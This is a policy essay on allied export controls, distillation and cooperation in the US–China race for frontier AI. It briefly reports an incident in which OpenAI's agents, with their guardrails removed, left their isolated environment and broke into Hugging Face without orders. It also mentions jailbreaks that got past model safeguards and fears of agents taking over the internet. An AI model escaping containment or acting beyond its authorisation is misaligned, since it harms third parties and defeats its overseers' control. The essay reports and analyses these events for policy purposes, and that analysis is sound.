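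Tacit limits also require each side to recognise which of the other's actions were deliberate, and AI agents make this harder. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into the company Hugging Face. OpenAI had removed the agents' usual guardrails for security tests and had meant to confine them to an isolated environment. Nobody had ordered the intrusion. Bloomberg reported that it took hours and that a person would probably have needed weeks. Both companies had strong reasons to resolve the matter quickly, but if a military contractor's agents had entered a Chinese network, Beijing would have had little reason to believe it was an accident.

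## Do allied controls on chips and models slow a race or feed it?

Inspectors have almost nothing to count when they look for cyber tools, but the AI models that can now write these tools run on large numbers of advanced chips. Only a few companies make those chips or the machines that produce them, and nearly all are in the United States or places that rely on it for defence. Since 2022 the US government has used this position to hold back Chinese AI. Supporters of the controls hope to preserve a lead that would let democracies proceed more carefully. Critics think the Chinese government sees the controls as a reason to race harder.

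### A supply chain with few suppliers

A developer needs tens of thousands of specialised processors to train a frontier model, and no country makes them alone.

| Place | What it supplies | Main companies |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Chip designs, design software, and machines that deposit, etch and inspect the layers of a chip | Nvidia, Synopsys, Applied Materials |
| Netherlands | Lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light | ASML |
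| Japan | Machines that coat and clean silicon wafers, and light-sensitive chemicals | Tokyo Electron, JSR |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of most of the world's advanced processors | TSMC |
| South Korea | Most high-bandwidth memory, the stacked chips that feed data to a processor | SK Hynix, Samsung |

ASML is the hardest of these companies to replace. Only its machines print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, whose 13.5-nanometre wavelength allows the finest lines. The Dutch government has kept these machines out of China since 2019, at Washington's urging. Chinese factories use older machines with 193-nanometre light and expose each layer several times to get similar results, which takes longer and ruins more chips.

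High-bandwidth memory is also scarce in China, and the United States has restricted its sale there since December 2024. Huawei, China's leading chip designer, used Chinese-made memory in only about 16% of its AI chips in 2026, according to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*. For the rest, it relied on stockpiles, smuggling and slower substitutes.

### The controls since 2022

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began to require licences for selling China the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. American equipment makers lost orders, while the Dutch company ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron could still supply many of the same Chinese factories. Over the next few months, American officials asked the Dutch and Japanese governments to impose similar restrictions. They could also threaten to restrict the two companies' sales directly, because the United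 States claims authority over some foreign products that rely on American technology, and most advanced chipmaking machines do. In January 2023 both governments agreed to introduce their own controls, but the three governments never published the agreement. Japan's rules took effect that July and the Dutch ones in September, and neither named China.

The American limit on chips depended partly on how fast a chip could exchange data with others, so Nvidia soon got around it by selling China versions with slower connections that could calculate just as fast. In October 2023 the Commerce Department switched to a measure based on computing power per unit of chip area. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the department also extended the licence requirements to 43 countries, to stop Chinese buyers from using intermediaries, and covered more types of equipment,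 apparently to match the Dutch and Japanese lists.

President Trump has both loosened and tightened the controls. In January 2026 his administration approved sales to China of the H200, one of Nvidia's most powerful chips. About ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba and Tencent, reportedly received American clearance to buy it. But Turner's *Pax Silica* cites a Reuters report that deliveries were still unresolved by mid-May, partly because Beijing wanted its companies to depend less on foreign chips.

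Chinese companies that could not buy Nvidia's best chips could still legally rent them in data centres abroad, as A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains. On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department released a rule to restrict this, which National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) describes. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows the centre will give a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. A data centre owner also needs permission before using chips it already has to rent a Chinese company more than that amount. The rule treats companies from Russia, Iran and other countries under US arms embargoes the same way.

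The limit equals about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). DeepSeek reported using about 2.8 million chip-hours to train V3, its December 2024 model, which would take about five months on 750 similar chips. The rule therefore allows enough computing power for work that was impressive two years ago, but far too little to train a frontier model today.

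The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a high risk that someone will pass them on to China. It formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era plan that sorted countries into three tiers and that the Trump administration never enforced.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) calls the November rule the largest expansion of advanced-computing controls under Trump. The rule took effect on 19 November, but data centres with existing Chinese customers have 90 days to obtain a licence, so its effects will not be visible before 2027. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) says officials will review applications case by case, so the effects will also depend heavily on how they use their discretion.

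### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the United States and six partners (Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore and South Korea) signed the declaration that founded Pax Silica, a grouping meant to secure the supply of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs that AI depends on. By the summer of 2026, 24 countries had signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*. The declaration does not appear to be binding and, unlike CoCom, it does not let each member block another's sale.

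On 15 November 2026 ten of the participants signed a further text, the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. They reaffirmed their cooperation in enforcing their "respective policies" on sensitive technology, which leaves each government to set its own. They also resolved to set up working groups. The five proposed so far cover subjects such as supply chains and the adoption of AI, but none covers limits on what the participants themselves build.

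The Netherlands and Taiwan, home to the two companies that China would find hardest to replace, did not sign in San Francisco. Taiwan takes part in Pax Silica without being a signatory and has endorsed it in a joint statement with the United States. Singapore signed in San Francisco, and the next day Washington put it on the list of five countries to which American suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips.

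### How far behind is China?

80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit sympathetic to slowing AI down, reports that the United States makes about 50 times as much AI computing power as China. But the leading American developers have access to only about 16 times as much compute (chips and the data centres and electricity to run them) as Chinese ones, because Chinese developers also use American chips. Those chips will probably provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027.

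Some of the chips reach China legally. In 2026 Chinese companies bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just below the limits. These cards are normally used for games and design. Other chips are smuggled. One network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved, or tried to move, at least $160 million worth.

Renting chips abroad has been the largest channel around the controls. In 2025 four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives because sending their training data over the internet could have taken months. They had rented about 300 servers with Nvidia chips there and planned to bring home a trained model. Officials had known about the problem for some time. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded when the Biden administration issued its three-tier plan, the analyst Dylan Patel said that Malaysia had added about three gigawatts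 of data-centre capacity in a few years, much of it for Chinese companies. Three gigawatts was as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024.

Enforcement can work when a transit country helps. After the United States threatened to restrict chip shipments to Malaysia, the Malaysian government began requiring permits to export the chips. Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore then fell by about 80%.

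The American lead in chips has produced a much smaller lead in models. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to the Epoch AI figures in ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which is within the range of other 2026 estimates. The article adds about two months to that gap to account for American models that are still in internal use.

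The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has estimated how large the gap would be if only compute mattered. From the past relationship between compute and capability, it concludes that a 16-fold advantage should produce a lead of about 13 months. Sixteen is two doubled three more times, or four doublings from equality, so each doubling is worth about 13 ÷ 4 = 3.25 months:

lead from compute = 3.25 months × log₂(American compute ÷ Chinese compute)

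If H200 sales doubled China's compute, the ratio would fall to 8 and the lead due to compute would shrink to 9.75 months. If the November rule halved China's compute, the ratio would rise to 32 and the lead would grow to 16.25 months. A control that changes China's supply by a few per cent would change that lead by days.

These figures do not show how much of the lead is due to export controls. China's six leading AI companies together earn about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, so they would probably have fewer chips even without the controls. The controls seem to have limited what Chinese factories can make, since those factories cannot buy extreme ultraviolet machines at any price.

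### Learning from a rival's answers

The actual gap is roughly half of what IFP's compute estimate implies. IFP attributes most of the difference to distillation, in which a developer sends a strong model a very large number of questions, records its answers and, if possible, its reasoning, and trains a weaker model to produce the same text. This takes much less compute than having the weaker model discover good methods by trial and error.

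In January 2025, DeepSeek showed how well distillation works using its own models. It trained a mid-sized model by trial and error, rewarding it for correct answers, and the model solved 47% of the problems in a hard mathematics competition. When DeepSeek instead trained the same starting model on worked solutions from R1, a much larger DeepSeek model, it solved 73%. IFP used experiments like these to estimate that distillation from American models saves Chinese developers about 6.5 months. By the formula above, that is equivalent to two doublings, or four times as many chips.

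On 8 September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. They named DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The White House had made a similar accusation in April, but the practice continued, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). This time the agencies described what each company had done. *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that they accused Moonshot, for example, of taking millions of exchanges from Claude and GPT models.

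American companies do not offer these models in China, so the developers allegedly went through "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that hide the origin of requests. They spread requests over pools of paid accounts to stay below usage limits. The agencies thought the Chinese government probably knew about this, according to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026). They also disputed DeepSeek's claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because that sum left out the cost of the data it had obtained by distillation.

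China's commerce ministry called the accusations groundless. In Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026), a spokesperson described distillation as a common and neutral technique, said that American companies had distilled Chinese models too, and promised countermeasures if the U.S. government punished Chinese companies. Global Times' *China rejects US claim of AI distillation* also reports the ministry's complaint that American companies impose unfair geographic restrictions on their users.

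The ministry is right that distillation is a normal technique, but the American complaint is about developers who use disguised accounts to copy models whose owners forbid it. Most of the best Chinese models are free to download, so American developers can distil them without disguised accounts.

Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning. Anthropic says early evidence suggests its measures have cut the data distillers obtain by 90 to 99%, but it expects distillers to find workarounds. ChinaTalk points out that a model used for programming must still reveal its code and the steps it takes, and Chinese developers can test that code and learn from it. MeriTalk's *CISA, NSA, FBI Warn Chinese AI Firms Are Targeting US Models* reports that the American agencies also want to share information with allies because the intermediaries operate across borders.

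### A lead as a supply of time

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower development of frontier AI in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), because AI systems had begun to speed up the development of their own successors and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face without orders. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar group of agents might be able to take over the entire internet. He proposed that training continue more slowly, that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

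Amodei's argument for export controls follows from this plan. In a passage quoted in *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026), he argues that if democracies slow down by more than their lead, Chinese projects will overtake them, take the same risks with less care, and perhaps gain the means to dominate them militarily. He therefore wants the lead to be "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*. He asks Washington to withhold advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China, stop smuggling and unauthorised distillation, and restrict remote access to data centres.

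Suppose the United States is eight months ahead and its companies delay their progress to work on safety. If China continues at full speed, each month of delay uses up a month of the lead. Diffusion, meaning distillation, theft and the ordinary spread of ideas, might halve the lead to four months before the delay starts. But a rival that learns from American models also learns less when those models improve more slowly. The last column assumes that China loses half a month for every month the American companies delay.

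| Months of delay for safety | Lead left, no diffusion | Lead left, diffusion halves it | Lead left, diffusion halves it but China also slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 2 | −2 | 1 |
| 8 | 0 | −4 | 0 |

Diffusion cuts the tolerable delay from eight months to four if China keeps going at full speed. If China's progress depends on America's to the degree assumed here, the tolerable delay returns to eight months. ChinaTalk makes a similar argument and concludes that the United States would lose less of its lead by slowing down than many people expect. Nobody has measured how strong this dependence is, and it might weaken once Chinese developers knew they had to manage alone.

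If only the Americans slow down, they can delay a dangerous level of capability only by the length of their lead, however long the slowdown lasts. At half speed they could make an eight-month lead last 16 months, but that level would still arrive only eight months later than otherwise. Amodei thinks an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk. The present lead is too short to allow that unless controls lengthen it or China slows down too.

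Others think safety will take far longer. Amodei published a second essay on 30 November. Lifland (2026), of the AI Futures Project, replied the next day in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that very low risk would require many years of slowdown. No plausible lead over China is that long. Lifland would rather pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If Beijing refuses, his fallback is to hold China back.

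A lead over China also does nothing for safety unless American companies use the extra time to take more care. KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) reports that President Trump supports controls on the most advanced chips but dismissed calls for a slowdown as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could help China. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he has also said "whoever wins AI wins". Under that policy, export controls would widen the lead over China while American companies kept racing one another at full speed. A wider lead would remove one excuse for cutting corners, but the companies would still have many others because they compete with one another.

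### The view from Beijing

Chinese officials noticed that Amodei asked for both cooperation and containment in the same essay. The state newspaper Global Times called the essay a Cold War playbook for AI. Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei accepts that pacing will eventually need China's help while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University pointed out that Anthropic competes with China's open models. *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reported both reactions.

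Much of this is propaganda, but the suspicion behind it is reasonable. A Chinese official who reads that Americans will slow down only as long as they stay ahead can infer that the plan requires China to stay behind. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, accepts that Beijing will not agree to be permanently second. He concludes that Washington should seek a deal that binds both countries by threatening to throttle China's progress. Under this plan, unlike Amodei's, China could end the pressure by agreeing to the deal.

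Some signs suggest the controls could be useful in a negotiation. Jiang Tianjiao of Fudan University said in a syndicated story carried by NDTV that China would like the United States to remove export controls and trade blacklistings if it wants cooperation on AI. Despite the controls, the two governments have agreed to hold a dialogue on AI. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) think China's rejection of pacing may not last. Singer expects it could change if Chinese companies saw evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models.

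A very large American lead might itself be dangerous, too. Bauschard cites a 2025 warning by FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to artificial general intelligence, they might act against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. Taiwan would be the most likely battlefield, and it is also the main source of the chips because TSMC's factories are there. Nobody knows how likely such an attack is. The danger would probably be greatest if Beijing expected the lead to become permanent and saw no agreement that could prevent it.

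Many critics, including Nvidia's co-founder Jensen Huang, who had a commercial interest in selling chips to China, have argued that controls push China to build its own chip industry. China had invested heavily in that industry for years before 2022, but the controls gave Huawei customers who could no longer easily buy from Nvidia. But when Washington offered to sell a better chip, the H200, Beijing told its companies to hold off in order to protect domestic suppliers. If Beijing will limit imports anyway, relaxing the controls may do little to slow its drive for self-sufficiency.

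China has also learned to retaliate. It dominates the supply of rare earths, metals used in missiles, drones and many other products. In September 2025 the United States extended its trade blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. After trade talks with China, it suspended that rule for a year, until 10 November 2026 (Swanson, 2025, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*). According to NDTV, Xi forced the suspension by using China's hold on rare earths. China might therefore stop an American control without offering any restraint in AI.

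### Why allies break ranks

Allies that share the goal of slowing China still have a reason to let others bear the lost sales. Suppose suppliers in three countries each give up $2 billion of Chinese sales a year. If one resumes selling and takes all the orders, it gains up to $6 billion a year, while the other two each lose $2 billion without slowing China. Each government also has to trust the others' customs officers and licensing offices.

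Some of these suppliers depend on China more than others. In 2024 it provided more than a third of ASML's sales and about two-fifths of Tokyo Electron's. Chinese factories had time to stock up in the months between the Dutch announcement and the start of the controls. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third, although part of the rise came from a backlog of older orders. Beijing can also punish allies. Three days after the Dutch government published its rules in June 2023, China announced restrictions on exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used to make chips.

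South Korea faces a different problem, because Samsung and SK Hynix make much of their memory chips in factories inside China. Washington first gave them a one-year waiver to keep equipping those plants, then an open-ended one in 2023. In 2025 it replaced that waiver with permission that the companies must renew every year. Yearly renewal gives American officials more control but makes it harder for the companies to plan factories that take years to pay off.

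Most burden-sharing has come through exemptions like these. In October 2023 the Commerce Department made licences easier to get for some products that face foreign competition, and let companies from friendly countries keep some of their supply arrangements in China. In December 2024 it extended American authority to more foreign-made chipmaking equipment but exempted Japan and the Netherlands, which had controls of their own. The exemption rewarded governments for matching American rules. Allies have no common fund to compensate companies for lost sales. Washington has given TSMC, Samsung and SK Hynix large subsidies, but for building factories in the United States.

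The United States has also weakened its case. In December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200 to China and that the US government would take 25% of the proceeds. A Dutch minister who has to explain why ASML must turn away Chinese customers could fairly ask why Nvidia doesn't have to do the same.

The November rule also burdens some companies more than others. Recipients headquartered in the United States don't need the new licence for the five listed countries if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). An American cloud company in Malaysia can therefore get advanced chips more easily than a Malaysian competitor. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Washington needs that kind of help to find smuggled chips.

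## Can allies agree among themselves on frontier AI?

The United States needs its allies' help to make chip controls work, while they rely on American companies for the best AI models. Each side can hurt the other, but the American side can do it faster. If the Netherlands stopped exporting chipmaking machines, American developers could keep using the chips they already had. An American company can switch off a model for all its foreign customers in an evening, as Anthropic did in June 2026.

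### Two fears and a temptation

In *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics* (1984), the political scientist Glenn Snyder described two fears that affect any alliance. A state may fear abandonment, in which a partner leaves the alliance or fails to help when it matters, and entrapment, in which a partner drags it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Easing one fear tends to worsen the other. A government that follows its partner closely gives the partner less reason to leave, but finds it harder to stay out of the partner's quarrels. The government that depends more on the alliance usually worries more about abandonment.

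*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis, Barry and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem for mid-sized economies, which it calls "bridge powers". If these countries rely on American or Chinese models, they risk losing access, receiving only weaker versions or paying more, but they may fall behind economically and militarily if they avoid those models to stay independent.

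Some allies have reason to fear entrapment too. Dutch and Japanese companies have given up some sales to China and risked Chinese retaliation because Washington asked for export controls. An accident with an American model could also harm people in countries that had no say in how fast its developer worked.

Allies are also tempted to let someone else pay. Suppose that testing new models for dangerous abilities costs $100 million a year and is worth $30 million to each of nine allies and $150 million to a tenth, which is more exposed. The tenth will pay for the testing by itself, and the others can benefit without contributing. If the tenth loses interest, the testing stops, although the other nine would together gain $270 million from it. In 1966 the economists Mancur Olson and Richard Zeckhauser found a similar pattern in NATO, whose larger members tended to spend a bigger share of their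 income on defence. Access to a model is different, because its owner can refuse anyone who does not pay or cooperate.

### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in the second week of June 2026. It was a limited version of Mythos 5, which only selected customers could use because of its hacking ability. On 12 June, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend both models for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched the models off for everyone, including Americans. A US official confirmed in Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) that the order came from the Commerce Department.

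The letter did not explain the danger in detail. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a "jailbreak", a way around Fable's safeguards. The company had seen a demonstration that turned up a few minor, already known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that if the government recalled every model with such a narrow weakness, new releases would stop across the industry. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so. Amazon and other companies had reportedly warned the Commerce Department about the models, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026).

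The order treated British, Canadian and Japanese citizens the same as Chinese and Russian ones. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the release, but the order as written also covered the institute's British staff.

G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France three days later. The Canadian prime minister, Mark Carney, said on his way there that nobody had done anything wrong, but countries would be at fault if they failed to "build out and diversify", according to The Star's *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney says US AI restrictions underscore risks* (2026). At the opening dinner, several delegates suggested to the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, that a limited number of "trusted partners" should be exempt from the ban. The partners could be countries or companies, according to diplomats cited in The Straits Times' *G7 leaders discuss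 'trusted partners' access for cutting-edge US AI models*.

French President Emmanuel Macron said it was a "good thing" that American officials saw the danger of frontier models but called their response "strictly nationalist", according to SecurityWeek's *French President Urges US to Share Cutting-Edge AI*. He asked Washington to share its best models with other democracies and promised more money for French AI in case cooperation broke down. He also warned that nobody would buy American AI if it might be shut off at any moment, Japan Today reported.

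The European Commission was milder. Its president, Ursula von der Leyen, said it was in both sides' interest for the EU to use the best models, and praised American efforts to make companies release them responsibly. The Commission had reason to be polite because it was asking for access to Mythos to study the model's effects, and no European bank had access yet.

The G7's joint statement of 17 June promised closer coordination. It asked officials to study how frontier AI might affect financial stability, productivity and jobs, according to The Straits Times' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*. Studying these effects does not commit anyone to slow down or to keep a model available.

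Washington eased the order in two steps. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that "certain trusted partners" could use Mythos 5 again, according to Geo News' *Anthropic confirms US lifts export controls on advanced AI models* (2026). This time the phrase meant about 100 American organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, not the allies who had discussed it at Evian. On 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models after Anthropic agreed to look for and deal with security risks in them. The company began restoring access the next day.

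Foreign customers got the models back without the G7's scheme. But the US government could issue another such order, and it had already told OpenAI to limit a new model, GPT-5.6, to trusted partners, according to *US Govt Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Mythos 5, Fable 5*. Although the 18-day ban probably did little economic damage, it showed allies that they could lose a model without warning, for reasons Washington had not explained even to the company that made it.

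### Will allies build their own?

A country that fears losing access to a technology may decide to develop its own. In 1946 the US Congress cut Britain off from most of the nuclear research the two countries had shared during the war, and Britain tested its own bomb in 1952. If American allies reacted to the June order in the same way, more countries would join the race to develop frontier AI.

Several governments were already heading in that direction before the order strengthened the case for it. Japan and France agreed in April to encourage a wider variety of AI models and more resilient supply chains (Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026). The European Commission published plans to support European AI earlier in June. On 12 June, hours before Anthropic received its letter, Carney and Macron announced an agreement that would let the Canadian and French AI and defence industries exchange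 classified information (meadowlakeNOW, *Carney announces new intelligence exchange agreement with France*, 2026). Carney also said that day that his idea of middle powers uniting against "hegemons" was catching on (Gowling, *Carney says his middle-powers doctrine is 'gaining real traction'*, 2026).

Carney has since announced a $1.6 billion investment in Cohere, Canada's leading AI developer, according to Global News' *Canada joins AI safety declaration but without ‘teeth,’ what can it do?*. That is a lot of money for a national AI company but not for a frontier one. Abecassis and colleagues projected these costs in November 2025:

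| Billions of US dollars | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading training run | 0.5 | 1.1 | 2.8 | 6.6 |
| Leading computing cluster | 3.0 | 5.7 | 10.8 | 20.6 |

Canada's investment would pay for less than a quarter of one leading training run in 2028.

The allies also have far fewer chips. In October 2025 the United States had computing power equal to about 1,079,000 Nvidia H100 chips, and China had 231,000. The other six G7 countries had 79,000 between them. At the Institute for Progress's rate of 3.25 months per doubling of compute, the American lead over those six would be:

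3.25 × log₂(1,079,000 ÷ 79,000) ≈ 12 months

So even if the six countries used all their chips for one project, they would be about a year behind the United States on compute alone. They could narrow the gap by learning from other developers' models, as Chinese companies have, but they also lack experience with projects of this scale.

For now, the June order has probably done more to make customers look for a second supplier than to create contenders for the lead. Aidan Gomez, the head of Cohere, told the G7 that democracies should make sure they produce "the second most capable AI" as well as the best, so that China does not.

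If an allied project did catch up, it could make the race more dangerous. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the chance of disaster among hostile, fully informed teams is 42% with two teams, 53% with three and 61% with four. A single joint project would therefore be safer than two national ones but more dangerous than none. The model gives every team the same chance of being strong, so it overestimates the danger from a newcomer that starts a year behind.

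### Testing models together

Allies have found it easier to cooperate on testing models than on sharing them. Britain and the United States set up the first government AI safety institutes after the Bletchley Park summit of 2023, and soon agreed to work together. In Seoul in 2024, ten countries and the EU agreed to form a network of such institutes (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, *Defense Against the AI Dark Arts*, 2024). When the network first met that November, its members were Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

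The American and British institutes tested an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024 and got around most of the safeguards they tested. In a later exercise led by Singapore, members of the network tested two open models in ten languages and found that safeguards tended to be somewhat weaker outside English. An institute that worked only in English would have missed this. All these models were far weaker than today's.

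Companies still have most of the money and expertise for such tests, and an institute usually sees an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. The institutes also don't decide whether models are released. Joint tests could still have helped in June, when the Commerce Department and Anthropic disagreed about how serious one jailbreak was. If several allied institutes had tried the same jailbreak on Fable and on rival models, the leaders at Evian would have had evidence that came from neither side.

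A country can also benefit from shared results without contributing. Britain has one of the most capable institutes, and other governments can read much of what it publishes without paying. Under a fair arrangement, each country might pay according to its income or specialise, as Singapore did with languages.

### The Paris Call

At Evian, Sam Altman of OpenAI asked for an international forum to set accepted standards for testing. On 9 November Macron held a follow-up meeting, which about 50 people attended in Paris or by video. It produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway signed it, as did ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Haber's *Yapay zeka risklerine karşı ortak adım* ("A joint step against AI risks") also lists four civil-society signatories, including LawZero, AI researcher Yoshua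 Bengio's safety organisation.

The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone and the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part without signing. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

The signatories promised to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks, building on what already exists, according to Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026). ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas* (2026) ("Macron brings together governments and technology companies") gives a fuller account of the commitments:

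| Subject | What the signatories promised |
|---|---|
| Testing | Evaluate models for cyberattacks, for nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and for loss of control; put non-sensitive results in a public collection |
| Warnings | Improve early warning and reporting of serious incidents; study a new mechanism for international cooperation; give whistleblowers safe channels |
| Developers' duties | Disclose known risks, let qualified outsiders test models, and have a way to interrupt them |
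| Governments' duties | Clarify who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders |

The French AI safety research centre CeSIA complained that the Call "lacks teeth". The Call sets no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) found no timetable or sanctions in the French announcement. Florian Martin-Bariteau of the University of Ottawa told Global News that he did not object to the text, but that voluntary promises had failed before and would fail again without regulators to follow up on them.

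The list of signatories is a more serious weakness. None of the six states is home to a frontier AI company. OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed, make up a large part of the frontier, but Google, which competes directly with both, did not sign. If the commitments proved burdensome, Google could gain by ignoring them. The commitments also do not rule out racing, since a developer could disclose its risks, admit testers, install an off switch and still work as fast as possible.

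The provisions on warnings may be the most useful. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the two companies had to sort it out between themselves. Both have now signed the Call. If the Call leads to a working warning system, governments would hear about the next such accident early and be less likely to mistake it for an attack. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that a promise to slow down would also be easier to trust if outside testers could see how far each company had got.

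Britain and Japan were open to cooperation. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, offered the help of the AI Security Institute and wants to put AI high on the agenda when Britain leads the G20 in 2027. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, called for more exchange on risk assessment but said that countries could choose different ways to oversee models. There seems to be broad allied support for measuring risks together, but much less for agreeing on how to respond to alarming results.

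### A common threat assessment

Zelikow and colleagues want a small group of allies to go much further than the institutes have. The group would study what hostile governments or other attackers could do with the most advanced AI, and what might happen if people lost control of a model. Its staff would sometimes train models to cause harm, much as vaccine researchers work with dangerous germs. This would help governments prepare defences and recognise signs that someone else was doing the same.

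Zelikow and colleagues would build the group around the American and British institutes and admit other allies on their merits. They would not automatically admit the rest of the Five Eyes, because that partnership began with a different task, intercepting communications. The group would advise regulators but would not regulate companies itself.

Only two governments and a few companies would have to agree at the start, which makes the plan more practical than most. They also need each other, because the governments have secret intelligence about rivals and the companies have the models and most of the experts. But another order like the one in June could remove every British member of a joint team overnight, so Britain would need a firm exemption for its evaluators before relying on the arrangement.

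A shared assessment might help allies agree on restraint. A government that doubts an American warning about China, or a company's warning about its own model, now has few ways to check it. If allied experts reached the same conclusion from the same evidence, the warning would be harder to dismiss as a sales pitch or an excuse for trade controls. But the experts might also conclude that China was closer to the frontier than expected, which would strengthen the case for racing.

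China would have trouble telling whether a laboratory was building harmful models for defence or for attack. This is another case of the security dilemma, and China could respond by building a similar laboratory. The allies could reduce the suspicion a little by publishing their findings on loss of control, which also endangers China. Zelikow and colleagues would also let China join a wider group on AI safety if it set up an institute, but would keep it out of the defence work.

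### A joint project

Allies could also build frontier AI together. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers one version, a partnership of allied governments and companies under American leadership. It would guarantee allies access, and it could reduce the number of competing teams if American companies merged their most advanced work. But Washington and the companies would have to give up some control over a technology in which they already lead. The allies could offer money, electricity and parts of the chip supply chain in return. China would probably see the partnership as a bloc built to stay ahead of it.

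Abecassis and colleagues propose a project without the United States. They argue that training a model costs the same however many people use it, so countries that share the cost can afford a much better model than any could alone. Their proposal relies partly on five planned European "gigafactories" with at least 100,000 AI chips each by 2027. They also count on talent, because 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. The 87 include people who have moved to American companies and might not want to come back.

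Abecassis and colleagues do not expect the project to match American spending. They point to Mistral and DeepSeek, which came fairly close to the frontier for less money. DeepSeek is a doubtful example, given American accusations of distillation. Airbus shows that European governments can build a serious competitor together, but the company, which began in 1970, did not deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003.

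Members would have to settle where to put the data centres, who pays and who may use the model for military purposes. In practice, they would also need American permission, because most of the chips would come from Nvidia and Washington could restrict their export. The project would therefore replace dependence on American models with dependence on American chips. This is still an improvement, because a country keeps the chips it has bought but can lose access to a hosted model at once.

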